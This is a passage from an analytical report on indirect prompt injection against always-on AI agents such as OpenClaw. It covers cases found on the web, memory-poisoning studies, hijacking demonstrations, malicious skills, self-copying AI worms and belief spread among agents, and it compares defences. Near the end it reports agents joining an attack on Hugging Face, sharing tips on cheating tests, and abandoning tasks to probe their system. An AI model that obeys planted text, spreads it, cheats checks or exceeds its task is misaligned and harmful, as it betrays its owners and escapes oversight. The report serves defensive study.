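Two security companies have published individual cases. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, describes twelve, along with what the team believes was the first real attempt to fool an AI system that reviews advertisements. In that attempt, a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount contained 24 hidden attempts to make the reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this had worked on a real ad reviewer. Its other cases include a spa that asks for only positive reviews and a page that tries to make an agent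 buy a subscription.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents ten cases that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites. In one, the page gives an agent everything it needs to send $5,000 through PayPal. Others are meant to obtain a secret key, delete what may be a backup folder or direct donations to a payment link. Sewani calls the PayPal text a weapon meant for immediate use, but doesn't identify an agent that paid. The site with the PayPal text is also on Unit 42's list, so the two reports partly cover the same few pages.

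Both companies sell products that block these attacks and recommend them in their reports. Their cases are real, but a collection of the most alarming examples can't show how common they are. In Unit 42's data, 14.2% of the instructions were meant to destroy data, while about 1% of Khodayari and colleagues' collection were destructive commands. The difference is probably due to where each team looked and how it classified what it found.

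Sewani also infers from similar wording on several sites that somebody is supplying attackers with organised tools. Uncoordinated copying would produce the same pattern, for example when a joke about AI spreads from site to site. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the Google and Forcepoint reports and concludes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

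Two cases from July 2026 look more like organised crime. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns discovered by Zscaler, another seller of security products. In one, a site posed as the documentation for a programming library and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. In the other, a site impersonated a cryptocurrency service and asked agents to treat it as the real one. The attackers had manipulated search results to bring visitors to both sites.

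Zscaler tested the fake documentation on its own agent with 26 models, and four made the payment. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the imitation cryptocurrency site as legitimate, but only when they had no trusted reference to the real one. A $3 fee is small enough to look like an ordinary step in a programming task, so this attack resembles the social engineering OpenAI describes more than it resembles most of the instructions found in Common Crawl, which are crude orders. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for planting instructions.

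### Social networks

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for Facebook, X or LinkedIn. Common Crawl contains little from them, and Google reserved social media for a separate study that doesn't seem to have appeared yet. The best social media measurements come from Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Its posts are public, and several teams have collected them in bulk.

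*The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) found that 9,247 of 2.6 million Moltbook posts (0.35%) matched at least one of 11 patterns typical of prompt injection. That rate is about 440 times the share of affected pages in Common Crawl. An agent that read 50 Moltbook posts a day would encounter a match roughly every six days. But the researchers didn't check the matches by hand, and some of the patterns also fit harmless technical posts.

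*The Substring Trap*, an online demonstration with data from a similar network, shows how many false matches such a search can produce. The first version of its scanner flagged 9.87% of 207,391 posts and comments. It searched for DAN, the name of a well-known trick for bypassing a model's rules, and also matched those letters inside words such as "redundant" and "dance". Matching only whole words cut the figure to 1.48%, and counting only phrases that strongly suggested an injection cut it to 0.083%.

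Other teams counted different things on Moltbook and got very different results. In *When Agents Talk* (2026), the research company 10a Labs classified 1.48% of 228,684 posts as explicitly malicious, a category that also covers ordinary scams and privacy leaks. A language model sorted the posts, and a security specialist then reviewed those it flagged as malicious. The company's broader figure of 18.28% includes insults and manipulative rhetoric. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) reports a similar figure, 18.4%, for posts containing any language that could prompt another agent to act, which would include much ordinary technical advice.

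| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *The Substring Trap* | Phrases that strongly suggest injection | 0.083% |
| Gautam and colleagues | Matches for 11 patterns | 0.35% |
| *When Agents Talk* | Explicitly malicious posts | 1.48% |
| *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* | Any language that prompts action | 18.4% |

Even the lowest figure is about 100 times the rate for web pages. A post is much shorter than most pages, so the gap per word is probably wider. But Moltbook is an extreme case because its readers are agents, which makes it an obvious place to leave instructions for them, and people can post there through agents' accounts. A network for humans may have far fewer posts with such instructions.

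Counts of prompt injection also leave out other forms of manipulation. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) classed 3.7% of the attacks it found on Moltbook as prompt injection and 31.9% as social engineering.

### An estimate for ten million agents

If ten million always-on agents each read 50 pages a day, they would read 500 million pages in total. At eight affected pages per million, they would encounter about 4,000 planted instructions a day. If they obeyed 1% of them, 40 instructions a day would succeed. The 1% is a rough figure between the 1.6% compliance rate across all of Khodayari and colleagues' trials and the 0.6% rate for the two closed models.

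Most of those 40 would do little harm, producing a silly summary, a refusal to read the page or an unearned recommendation. If the instructions that agents obeyed had the same mix of aims as those the researchers collected, about 150 a year would be destructive commands and about 12 would be attempts to obtain secrets. Even these would fail if the agent had nothing to delete or disclose.

The estimate could change most with what agents read. If 1% of page reads were of posts that had matches at the rate Gautam and colleagues found, those posts would add about 17,700 encounters a day, more than four times the original total. If agents kept to well-known sites and their software ignored headers, the total could fall well below 4,000.

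A single popular page could also cause more encounters than all the others combined. If somebody planted an instruction on a page that one agent in a hundred read each day, it would cause 100,000 encounters a day. The attackers in Zscaler's cases manipulated search results to try to get something like this reach. An average over Common Crawl can't capture the effect of such attacks, because it counts a page that nobody visits the same as one that millions of agents read.

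The compliance rate is uncertain too. At the 8% that small models reached with plain text, agents would obey 320 instructions a day. At the 0.21% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, they would obey about eight. OpenAI's tests used attacks built to succeed, though, and most text on the web is much cruder. The estimate also relies on a snapshot from October 2025, before OpenClaw existed, when there were far fewer always-on agents to target.

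## What memory and scheduled wake-ups add to the risk

Suppose the attacker in the Lisbon example uses the guest review to tell the agent to remember the attacker's booking site as its owner's favourite, rather than to change the booking. An assistant that discards its context after each session forgets this, and the attacker gets another chance only if the assistant reads the review again. An always-on agent may save the false preference in its notes. When the owner asks for a hotel in Rome a month later, the software copies the notes into the context, and the agent books through the attacker's site.

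An agent can treat a stored note as an instruction in a new session, even when nobody there has asked for what it describes. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *ZoneClaw* with a harmless habit, adding a short review of risks to every document. They stored the habit in OpenClaw's memory, then gave the agent 30 office tasks that didn't mention it. The agent added the review in 14. It never did so when the owner's request ruled the habit out, but owners can only rule out a habit they know about.

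An attack on memory therefore succeeds only if the agent stores the text and later acts on it. *MemHarmBench* (2026) separates these steps because an agent may keep an unauthorised rule without ever applying it.

### Lasting, delayed and unseen effects

Once the agent has stored a planted instruction, deleting the review no longer helps. Ordinary use doesn't reliably remove the instruction either. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) gave agents with poisoned memories up to five harmless tasks before testing them again. On OpenClaw, a stored rule about calendar events worked 90% of the time at first and 87% after the five tasks, while the success rate of a rule about email fell from 37% to 10%. A single success can also do more damage than the earlier arithmetic on repeated exposure suggests, because an agent that stores an instruction on the tenth day of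 a year may keep it for the other 355.

The delay makes the attack harder to catch, because the agent does nothing visibly harmful when it reads the page and there is no suspicious page to inspect by the time it acts. In Huang and colleagues' test of Claude Code with the Qwen3-Max model, the planted text caused a leak in 6% of the sessions where the agent first read it, and in 70% of new sessions once it was in memory. The gap may partly be because the first session was a quiz question, which gave the planted rule little chance to apply. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) proposes memory as a fourth element of Willison's lethal trifecta because of this delay.

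When an agent wakes on a schedule, its owner may not be there to notice a problem. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* that in the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026, wake-ups ran by default in the same session as the owner's conversation. Whatever the agent read during a wake-up was still in its context when the owner next wrote. The chat window didn't show what the agent had read or which tools it had used, and if the agent decided that nothing needed attention, the owner saw no message.

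Running on a schedule doesn't in itself seem to make a model easier to manipulate. When Ma and colleagues tested attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 of 60 succeeded during tasks the owner had requested and 47 of 60 during scheduled ones. Even an owner who is present may not notice an attack. In the scenarios where the stored text added a hidden extra action, such as copying a message to an outsider, the owner's task still succeeded every time the attack did.

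### What HiddenLayer and Zenity demonstrated

In early 2026, two security companies showed that an attacker could gain control of OpenClaw through text it read. By the end of HiddenLayer's demonstration, the researchers could run any command on the owner's computer, read the access keys for the owner's other services, and send the agent new orders. Their control carried over into new chat sessions, and each scheduled wake-up renewed it, by default every 30 minutes. *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw's default settings allowed all this. The software did not require the owner to approve the agent's actions or confine them to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, although owners could switch one on. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, includes the case in its investigation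 of OpenClaw.

In *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?*, Zenity's researchers report setting up their own channel to the agent, through which they could read, copy and delete the owner's files. They then extended this access to remote control of the whole computer. Their influence survived restarts and didn't depend on the channel they had first used. The attack worked with the default configuration and needed no flaw in the software.

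Both forms of control would have lasted until somebody found and removed everything the researchers had changed. However, a demonstration only has to work once, and neither company gives a success rate. On 4 February, *OpenClaw or Open Door?* (Underhill, 2026) reported no sign that anyone was using Zenity's method in real attacks. Both demonstrations also predate OpenClaw 2.0 by more than six months.

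### How often attacks on memory succeed

Several research teams have since measured how often attacks on OpenClaw succeed. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used a live agent with working Gmail and Stripe accounts, so a successful attack sent a real email or refunded a real payment. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of cases and also covers Hermes, a similar agent. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) has a wider benchmark that includes 60 tasks on stored notes and settings.

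| Test | Models | Size | Result on OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 scenarios, 5 agent personalities | Up to 91% saved and 76% later misled |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 | 88 cases per model, run 5 times | Harmful actions rose from 24.6% to 74.4% with poisoned memory |
| Dash and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | 3,240 cases | 34% stored; 17% of those took effect later |
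| Huang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 360 samples | 74% stored; 56% success in later sessions |
| Ma and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Plus | 480 trials | 77.5% success from start to finish |
| Niu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 60 tasks per model | 10% to 78%, depending on the model |

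Dash and colleagues' result is much lower than it looks. Multiplying their two rates for each type of attack and averaging the products gives about 5% for OpenClaw, compared with 43% for Hermes. They attribute the difference to design, since Hermes saves notes more freely and loads them into every session, while OpenClaw, as they describe it, consulted its notes only when the model chose to search them. Ma and colleagues describe OpenClaw as loading its notes at the start of each session, which may partly explain their higher figure of 77.5%.

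Researchers got these high rates without switching off OpenClaw's usual protections. Dash and colleagues kept the default prompts and memory settings, Zhang and colleagues kept the default shared session, and the undefended agent in Ma and colleagues' test was ordinary OpenClaw. But some of the tests made the attack easier in other ways. Wang and colleagues sent their test messages to the agent through Telegram, so their figures measure the effect of a poisoned memory and are weak evidence of how easily a web page could poison one. Huang and colleagues had the owner give the agent the document containing the planted text.

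Zhang and colleagues' highest figures come from conditions that strongly favoured the attack. They sent the agent to a single false post, surrounded it with approving comments, and then had the owner explicitly ask the agent to review the session and record anything useful. Without a request to save, the agent stored nothing false. When the false post was one of 20 in a feed, the agent saved false information in only 29% of runs, even when explicitly asked to record what was useful, and gave bad advice in a later session in 18%. The posts made false claims, for example that a vulnerable version of a program was ready for use, but contained no instructions, so a filter that looks for planted instructions would find little in them.

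The choice of model matters a great deal. In Niu and colleagues' test, the 10% was for Claude Opus 4.6 and the 78% was for GPT-5.1-Codex. But even Opus 4.6 went from 10% to 44% in Wang and colleagues' test after its memory was poisoned. None of the six teams tested GPT-6 Astra, Dots or Muse, though researchers found flaws in Muse that also exposed its memory.

### Why a site can rarely trace the cause

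Suppose a regular hotel guest's agent reads a planted instruction on another site on 20 May and, because of it, cancels the guest's booking on 3 June. The hotel's records show a correct login and a valid request. When the hotel asks, the guest truthfully denies having cancelled, but a guest trying to avoid a cancellation fee would say the same thing.

The evidence is in places the hotel can't search. The agent's notes and logs are on the owner's computer or in the platform's cloud, and the planted text was on someone else's page, which may have changed by the time anyone looks.

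Even an owner who opens the agent's notes may not find the cause. According to Palo Alto Networks, OpenClaw in January 2026 stored web text, the owner's commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no trust levels. The agent can therefore later treat a claim from a stranger's post as established fact, an effect that Zhang and colleagues call "source laundering". *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) also describes poisoned memory as difficult to attribute once the original text is gone. A fix proposed for OpenClaw in February would delete uneventful wake-ups from the session's transcript. This would remove some outside text from the context, but it could also leave investigators with less evidence.

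The hotel can still keep the exact time and full details of the request. An owner or platform willing to help would need these to find the matching action in its own logs, and could then trace that action back to the note that led to it.

### Protecting memory, and what it costs

Recording where each note came from would help prevent and investigate attacks. Ma and colleagues built a version of OpenClaw that records each note's source and limits what the note can influence. It has separate stores for the owner's fixed policy, trusted notes and claims from outside. The process that reads outside material can write only to the store for outside claims and can't take actions. A separate process checks these claims against the policy and the trusted notes, and promotes only those they support. The processes that plan and act never see the store for outside claims.

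With this arrangement, attacks succeeded in 6 of 480 trials, compared with 372 without it. Two attacks designed with knowledge of the defence failed in all 30 trials. Several parts of the design contributed to the protection. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 of 60 attacks succeeded on ordinary OpenClaw and none succeeded against the full system. When the researchers removed the distinction between the stores, 39 succeeded, and when they kept the stores but promoted every claim automatically, 34 did. When they removed only the comparison with the policy and the trusted notes, five attacks succeeded, but 46 of the 60 false claims reached the trusted store.

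The defence made the agent only slightly less useful, with the owner's task completed in 458 of the 480 trials, but the agent responds more slowly because its processes wait for one another. The prototype also separates these processes through prompts and tool permissions, which are weaker than barriers enforced by the operating system. Four other defences did much worse with Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaving between 60 and 97 successful attacks out of 120, compared with 97 with no defence. Ma and colleagues had to adapt those four defences for the comparison.

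Platforms can also keep outside text out of the agent's standing instructions. McCauley and colleagues criticised OpenClaw for building these instructions from material that the agent could edit. They recommend storing that material where the agent cannot write to it and having the owner approve any change. The agent would then lose the ability to adjust how it works, which is part of OpenClaw's appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reports a narrower change in OpenClaw version 2026.4.23, which moved contact names and location labels from the main prompt to a separate channel for untrusted data. The model still reads that channel, so David C's warning about labels also applies.

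Zhang and colleagues suggest running scheduled wake-ups in a separate session, though they didn't test the idea. The agent would then need a way to report what it found, and a summary could carry a false claim into the owner's conversation.

Screening notes before the agent saves them has given disappointing results. The best of four prompt-injection filters that Dash and colleagues tested caught 68% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. It caught 84% of attacks with recognisable commands or repetition, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work. Huang and colleagues found that a safety reminder in the prompt stopped OpenClaw from saving rules planted in PDFs and images, but still let through two-thirds of those planted in plain text. Once a rule was in memory, the reminder lowered attack success only from 98% to 97%. Niu and colleagues found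 that auditing memory and restoring earlier copies, as a hardened relative of OpenClaw does, lowered attack success by about one percentage point.

Expiry dates on an agent's notes would limit how long a planted instruction could wait. If notes from outside material expired after 30 days, an instruction stored on 20 May could not cause a cancellation in July. The 30 days would have to count from the day the agent read the outside text, because an agent that rewrites its notes could otherwise keep renewing them. The owner's preferences could last longer, but a platform can treat the two differently only if it has recorded their sources. Without such records, owners would have to keep repeating their dietary requirements and seat preferences as those notes expired too.

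When Wang and colleagues told the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its notes or its description of itself and its owner, successful malicious changes fell from 87% to 5%, but legitimate ones fell from 100% to about 6%. An owner who answered the requests could let the legitimate changes through, but would be interrupted often and might also approve a malicious note that looked sensible. A less disruptive rule would consult the owner only when a note from outside is about to affect a payment, a cancellation or another sensitive step.

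The last resort is a reset, which erases what the agent has learned about its owner along with anything an attacker has added. Restoring a copy from before the attack loses less, but someone has to know when the attack happened. After a compromise like Zenity's, clearing the memory would not be enough, because the researchers had also gained control of the computer. The owner would have to rebuild the machine and replace every password and access key on it. These repairs would not fix the cancelled booking, which the hotel in Rome would still have to sort out.

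## How one planted text or faulty service can reach many agents

Resetting an agent solves the problem for one owner. The hotel in Rome would have a much larger problem if 500 of its guests' agents picked up the same instruction and cancelled in the same week. This could happen through a malicious skill that many owners install, or through a fault in a service that many agents depend on. Agents also read what other agents write, so a hijacked agent might pass an instruction to others. A skill or a faulty service can affect only the owners who use it, but an instruction that agents copy to one another could keep spreading after its author has stopped planting it.

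### Skills that many owners install

Every owner who installs a given skill from ClawHub gets the same files. These include tags and trigger conditions, which Wang and colleagues say help the software choose the right skill for a task. The software can therefore use an installed skill without the owner mentioning it again.

Agents are supposed to follow their skills, so an attacker who writes a malicious skill doesn't have to disguise instructions as part of a web page. MITRE's *OpenClaw Investigation* (2026) found that third-party skills ran with all of the agent's permissions and could write directly to its memory. Any scripts in a skill are ordinary programs, so training the model to resist planted instructions doesn't make them safe.

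On 26 January 2026, security researchers demonstrated the danger with a skill they had made. Its hidden instruction let them run any code on an owner's computer, including code that could steal passwords. MITRE reports that they also exploited flaws in the marketplace's programming interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and that it had more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. They could probably have taken over fewer agents than that, because not everyone who downloads a skill installs it and the same flaws may have inflated the count.

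*Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers uploaded skills to ClawHub that contained hidden instructions or ordinary malware. Some of these skills added owners' machines to a botnet, a network of computers controlled by a criminal operator. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* reports that members of the criminal forum Exploit.in were discussing skills for the same purpose. Neither source counts the affected machines, so the scale is hard to judge.

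Vulnerable skills are much easier to count than malicious ones. Wang and colleagues cite a Cisco finding that 26% of about 31,000 public agent skills had at least one vulnerability. At that rate, an owner who installed ten skills at random would have a 95% chance of getting at least one vulnerable skill. But a vulnerability is usually a mistake that somebody else could exploit, so the 26% figure is weak evidence of how many authors meant harm.

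In March 2026, Ying and colleagues found that ClawHub did not rigorously audit skills or verify signatures before publishing them. They recommend checking a skill's description for hidden instructions and its code for unsafe operations. A signature would confirm who published a skill and that nobody had altered it since, but a dishonest publisher can still sign a malicious skill. Li, Li and Li (2026) point out in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* that an update can change what an extension does, so ClawHub would have to check every new version.

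Removing a malicious skill from ClawHub stops new downloads but leaves the copies that owners already have. Each owner has to hear about the problem and delete the folder. Meta can much more quickly correct the skills it writes for Muse's connectors, but a mistake in one could affect every Muse owner who uses that connector.

### Open control panels and a leaking database

OpenClaw owners can manage their agents through a control panel in a web browser. On 25 January 2026, a security researcher reported that anyone on the internet could reach hundreds of these panels. Through them, the researcher could read the agents' configuration files, which held credentials for connected accounts, and give the agents orders in the chat window. By having an agent use its skills, the researcher gained full control of its container, the isolated environment in which it ran. The agent could not tell that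 the orders came from a stranger because they arrived through its owner's channel.

Those owners had left their agents exposed, but a fault in OpenClaw itself could put careful owners at risk too. On 1 February, MITRE recorded a flaw that let an attacker take over an agent after its owner clicked one malicious link. The attacker could then switch off the agent's requests for confirmation and run commands outside its sandbox. Wang and colleagues also cite a report by Oasis Security that a malicious page could hijack an agent on the owner's computer during ordinary browsing.

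A fix for such a flaw protects only the owners who install it. Trend Micro cites a report that one in five organisations had OpenClaw running without IT approval, and an IT department that doesn't know about an agent won't update it.

The largest known exposure of agents' credentials came from Moltbook, the forum for agents, which opened on 28 January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said an AI assistant had written all of its code. Three days after the launch, the news site 404 Media reported that an unsecured database let anyone take control of any agent's account. Moltbook went offline to repair the fault and reset every agent's key.

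Researchers at the security company Wiz found that the code Moltbook sent to visitors' browsers contained a key to its database. The key gave full access to 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. An access token lets a program into an account without a password. The agents belonged to about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 each. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of hearing from Wiz.

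A stolen Moltbook token gave control of an agent's account on the forum, but not of its owner's computer. The key also allowed changes to the database, which was more dangerous for other agents. An attacker could have edited existing posts to show thousands of agents the same planted instruction at their next visit, under the names of authors they had read before.

Trend Micro blames misconfigured OpenClaw agents and unvetted skills for the exposure of millions of records, including tokens, email addresses and private messages. If that total includes data from the forum Moltbook, the explanation is unfair to the agents' owners, because the fault was in the forum's database and no setting on an owner's computer could have prevented the exposure.

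Large companies' services can have similar faults. In September, Zenity disclosed three flaws in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent service. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that an attacker could hijack a company's agent by entering text in a form for prospective customers, and make the agent hand over customer data. Salesforce had fixed all three flaws by 19 August, five weeks before Zenity published them.

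### Agents that read one another

Moltbook is the best-known place where always-on agents read one another's writing. Only agents whose owners have claimed them with a post on X can post, comment or vote, and humans can only read. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, and Schlicht has said they check the forum about every half hour. Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 and moved its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs. By 6 June the forum reported 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839, or 7%, had a verified human owner.

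An attacker could spread an instruction among agents that use a forum by planting it in a single post. One agent reads the post, obeys the instruction and publishes a copy. Other agents find the copy when they next check the forum, and some of them may do the same.

*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* measures how often agents post instructions and how others reply, using 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. The researchers searched the posts for commands and similar phrases, and classed 18.4% as able to prompt another agent to act. Among the replies they could classify, endorsements were more common than warnings or reminders of the rules, and very few were hostile.

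Endorsements could make an instruction more persuasive. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of OpenClaw's memory, a false post succeeded most often when approving comments surrounded it. But the Moltbook sample had only about one comment for every seven posts, so most posts probably received neither support nor criticism. The Moltbook study also measured what agents wrote, not what they did afterwards, and an agent may endorse an instruction without following it or follow it without replying.

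Much of Moltbook's activity may not have come from agents acting on their own. In the forum's first week, a Wired reporter posted there directly by imitating an agent's commands. CNBC found that people seemed to be explicitly directing posts and comments, and The Verge linked several prominent accounts to people with something to promote. In February Moltbook added a test meant to keep humans out, but a person can have an AI model solve it.

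This is a strong objection to treating Moltbook as a natural experiment in how agents behave. It matters less for the risk from planted instructions, because an attacker is normally a human anyway. A malicious post is just as dangerous to an agent reading it without supervision whether a person or another agent wrote it.

The objection is more serious for claims about spread. If owners tell their agents what to post, a phrase that appears in thousands of posts may have spread among people rather than agents. One owner with 88 agents can also publish the same text 88 times without any agent hijacking another. Researchers would need to know what each agent read before it posted, which public posts alone don't show.

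### When an instruction keeps spreading

A planted instruction keeps spreading on its own only if each hijacked agent hijacks more than one other on average. Epidemiologists use the same condition for diseases. Suppose an attacker hijacks 100 agents directly. If each hijacked agent hijacks an average of 0.5 others, the next rounds add 50, 25 and so on, and the total levels off near 200. If each hijacks an average of two, the tenth round alone adds 102,400.

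The average number of agents that each hijacked agent goes on to hijack depends on how many agents read its copies of the instruction and what share of them both obey it and pass it on. In the attacker's best case, every agent that obeys also passes it on. At the 3.77% success rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 27 agents would then have to read the copies for one more to be hijacked, on average. At GPT-6 Astra's 0.21%, about 476 would have to read them.

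A popular forum post could easily have 476 readers, so a low success rate doesn't rule out an outbreak. But those readers have to be new to the text. If hijacked agents post their copies on the same forum, many of the next readers will have already seen the text and ignored it. An instruction that spreads from a forum to email or shared files can reach agents that haven't seen it.

*AgentWorm* (2026) adds recovery to this calculation. In its model, each hijacked agent passes the instruction to *k* others per cycle, a share *p* of them become hijacked, and owners clean up a share *γ* of all hijacked agents per cycle. The average number of agents that one agent hijacks before its owner cleans it up is then

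ln(1 + *kp*) / −ln(1 − *γ*)

The formula's result exceeds one when *p* is greater than *γ* / (*k*(1 − *γ*)). With five contacts per cycle, the threshold is a success rate of about 1.1% if owners clean up 5% of hijacked agents. If they clean up half, the threshold rises to 20%.

Using success rates from its own tests on several models, *AgentWorm* calculates an average between 21 and 32, which implies that about 39% to 83% of attempts succeed. At these averages, it projects that more than 38,000 of an assumed 40,000 active OpenClaw agents would be hijacked once the outbreak levelled off. The same formula gives very different results with OpenAI's success rates.

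| Success rate per contact | Average if owners clean up 5% per cycle | Average if owners clean up 50% per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 83% (upper end implied by *AgentWorm*) | 32 | 2.4 |
| 39% (lower end implied by *AgentWorm*) | 21 | 1.6 |
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 3.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) | 0.20 | 0.02 |

An outbreak would die out among agents as resistant as Astra whether owners cleaned up quickly or slowly, but it would grow among agents as resistant as GPT-5.6 Sol if owners were slow. OpenAI's rates come from general attacks, though, and an attack may succeed less often when the planted instruction must also get itself copied.

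The clean-up rate is the least certain part of the model. If a cycle is one half-hourly visit to Moltbook, cleaning up 5% of hijacked agents per cycle leaves each one hijacked for ten hours on average. Many owners would take longer to notice, particularly when the instruction is in the agent's memory, and a slower clean-up makes an outbreak easier to sustain. In the model, every agent also meets five others per cycle, whereas many real agents may never read another agent's writing.

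### What makes agents pass something on

The most detailed experiments are in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. The researchers studied ideas that agents adopt and then urge on others. In one set-up, six agents shared a programming project, and the researchers gave one of them a belief and the aim of spreading it. That agent could only send messages, while the others could also edit files and write to a memory file. Each agent had 30 turns.

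The researchers tested four kinds of belief. Two were mostly harmless: devotion to whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems. The other two were that one country should dominate the world and that AI should dominate humans. Another language model rewrote the starting text over several generations and kept the versions that spread best. At the end, a model judged each agent's memory file, and the researchers counted the agent as converted only if the file clearly promoted the belief.

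Harmful beliefs spread less well than harmless ones, and the model made a large difference. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen 3.5 model were susceptible to the belief in AI dominance, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were immune. Concern for AI welfare spread in every model except DeepSeek V3.2, which didn't record it, apparently because it was less capable.

When agents did adopt a belief, it could displace their work. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents started a project to preserve whale sounds. In another, agents that had adopted the belief in AI dominance abandoned their programming task and began probing the system they were running on.

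When the first agent could message all the others, its belief spread much more easily than when it could reach only one, which then had to persuade the rest. The text had evolved to convert the first agent's direct contacts and usually failed to spread beyond them. To sustain an epidemic, an instruction has to keep spreading past the agents it converts directly.

Agents without a task or an established identity were more susceptible, so an idle agent browsing a forum may be at greater risk than one working on a task for its owner. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions made it almost immune, and such a warning is easy for a platform to add. But the warning may have to come before the agent adopts the idea, because Huang and colleagues found that a general safety reminder gave almost no protection against rules already in an agent's memory.

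Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". Their experiments probably overstate how easily an outbreak could begin, because the first agent received the belief in its standing instructions, which it is supposed to obey. An attacker on the open web would first have to hijack an agent through something it read. But the experiments relied on open persuasion, and an instruction hidden in a routine email could work without convincing an agent of anything.

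### Instructions that copy themselves

The idea of an AI worm, a text that makes models reproduce it, predates OpenClaw. In 2024, researchers from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and the software company Intuit built one called Morris II, after the worm that disrupted the internet in 1988. Elgan reports in *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* that they tested it on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open model LLaVA. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* explains that the text made a model repeat its input as output, where another AI system could read it. This was a laboratory test on the models of the time, so it is poor evidence of how current agents would respond.

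OpenAI found newer examples on 27 June 2026 and described them on 25 September. Its automated attacker, GPT-Red, had produced planted instructions that made an agent carry out a harmful task and copy the instructions somewhere another agent might read them. The copies went into email replies, files, code comments and Slack messages. In some tests, the agent also deleted a folder of reports or removed a security check from a software project.

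These tests used research versions of GPT-5.4-mini and, for Slack, GPT-5.5. According to Cross, in the published examples one agent copied the instruction but no second agent obeyed the copy, and all the actions took place in simulated tools. The tests therefore show that a model can be made to copy an instruction, but not how many agents each copy would hijack.

People expect agents to quote earlier messages in email replies and include extracts from sources in reports, so a platform can't forbid agents to repeat what they read. But it can limit how far the copies travel. Cross suggests requiring human approval before an agent sends bulk messages or overwrites shared files, which would reduce the number of new readers even if the model obeyed the planted text.

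OpenAI has made self-copying one of GPT-Red's explicit goals so that it can train future models to resist such attacks. Antipov (2026) reports in *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду* that the company also runs experiments with attacker models on its best-protected research computers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives a 0.21% success rate for indirect attacks in general, so the rate for instructions that copy themselves could be higher or lower.

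Researchers have also found this kind of weakness in commercial software. In July 2026, En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* disclosed an AI worm that spreads through Microsoft Word. The article's author, Håkon Måløy, had given Microsoft the details needed to reproduce the attack and waited 144 days before publishing, having twice agreed to extend the original 90-day period.

### Whether it has happened outside tests

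Nobody appears to have documented a planted instruction that kept spreading on its own among agents in real-world use. OpenAI saw no effects outside its simulations. The figure of 38,000 hijacked agents is a projection, and the Moltbook studies counted suspicious posts but did not trace an instruction from one agent to the next.

Agents have influenced one another on a large scale. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board in July, and 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also turned a wiki into a board for sharing tips on cheating in tests. But no outside attacker planted an instruction in either case. The agents were exchanging information that helped with their own tasks, so these incidents don't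 show that a self-copying text can keep spreading.

A small outbreak could still have escaped notice. If an instruction passed through five agents by email and then stopped spreading, the evidence would be split among the mailboxes and logs of five owners who might not know about each other. A large outbreak on a public forum would be easier to spot because it would produce thousands of similar posts, but investigators would still have to rule out people copying one another or one owner running many accounts.

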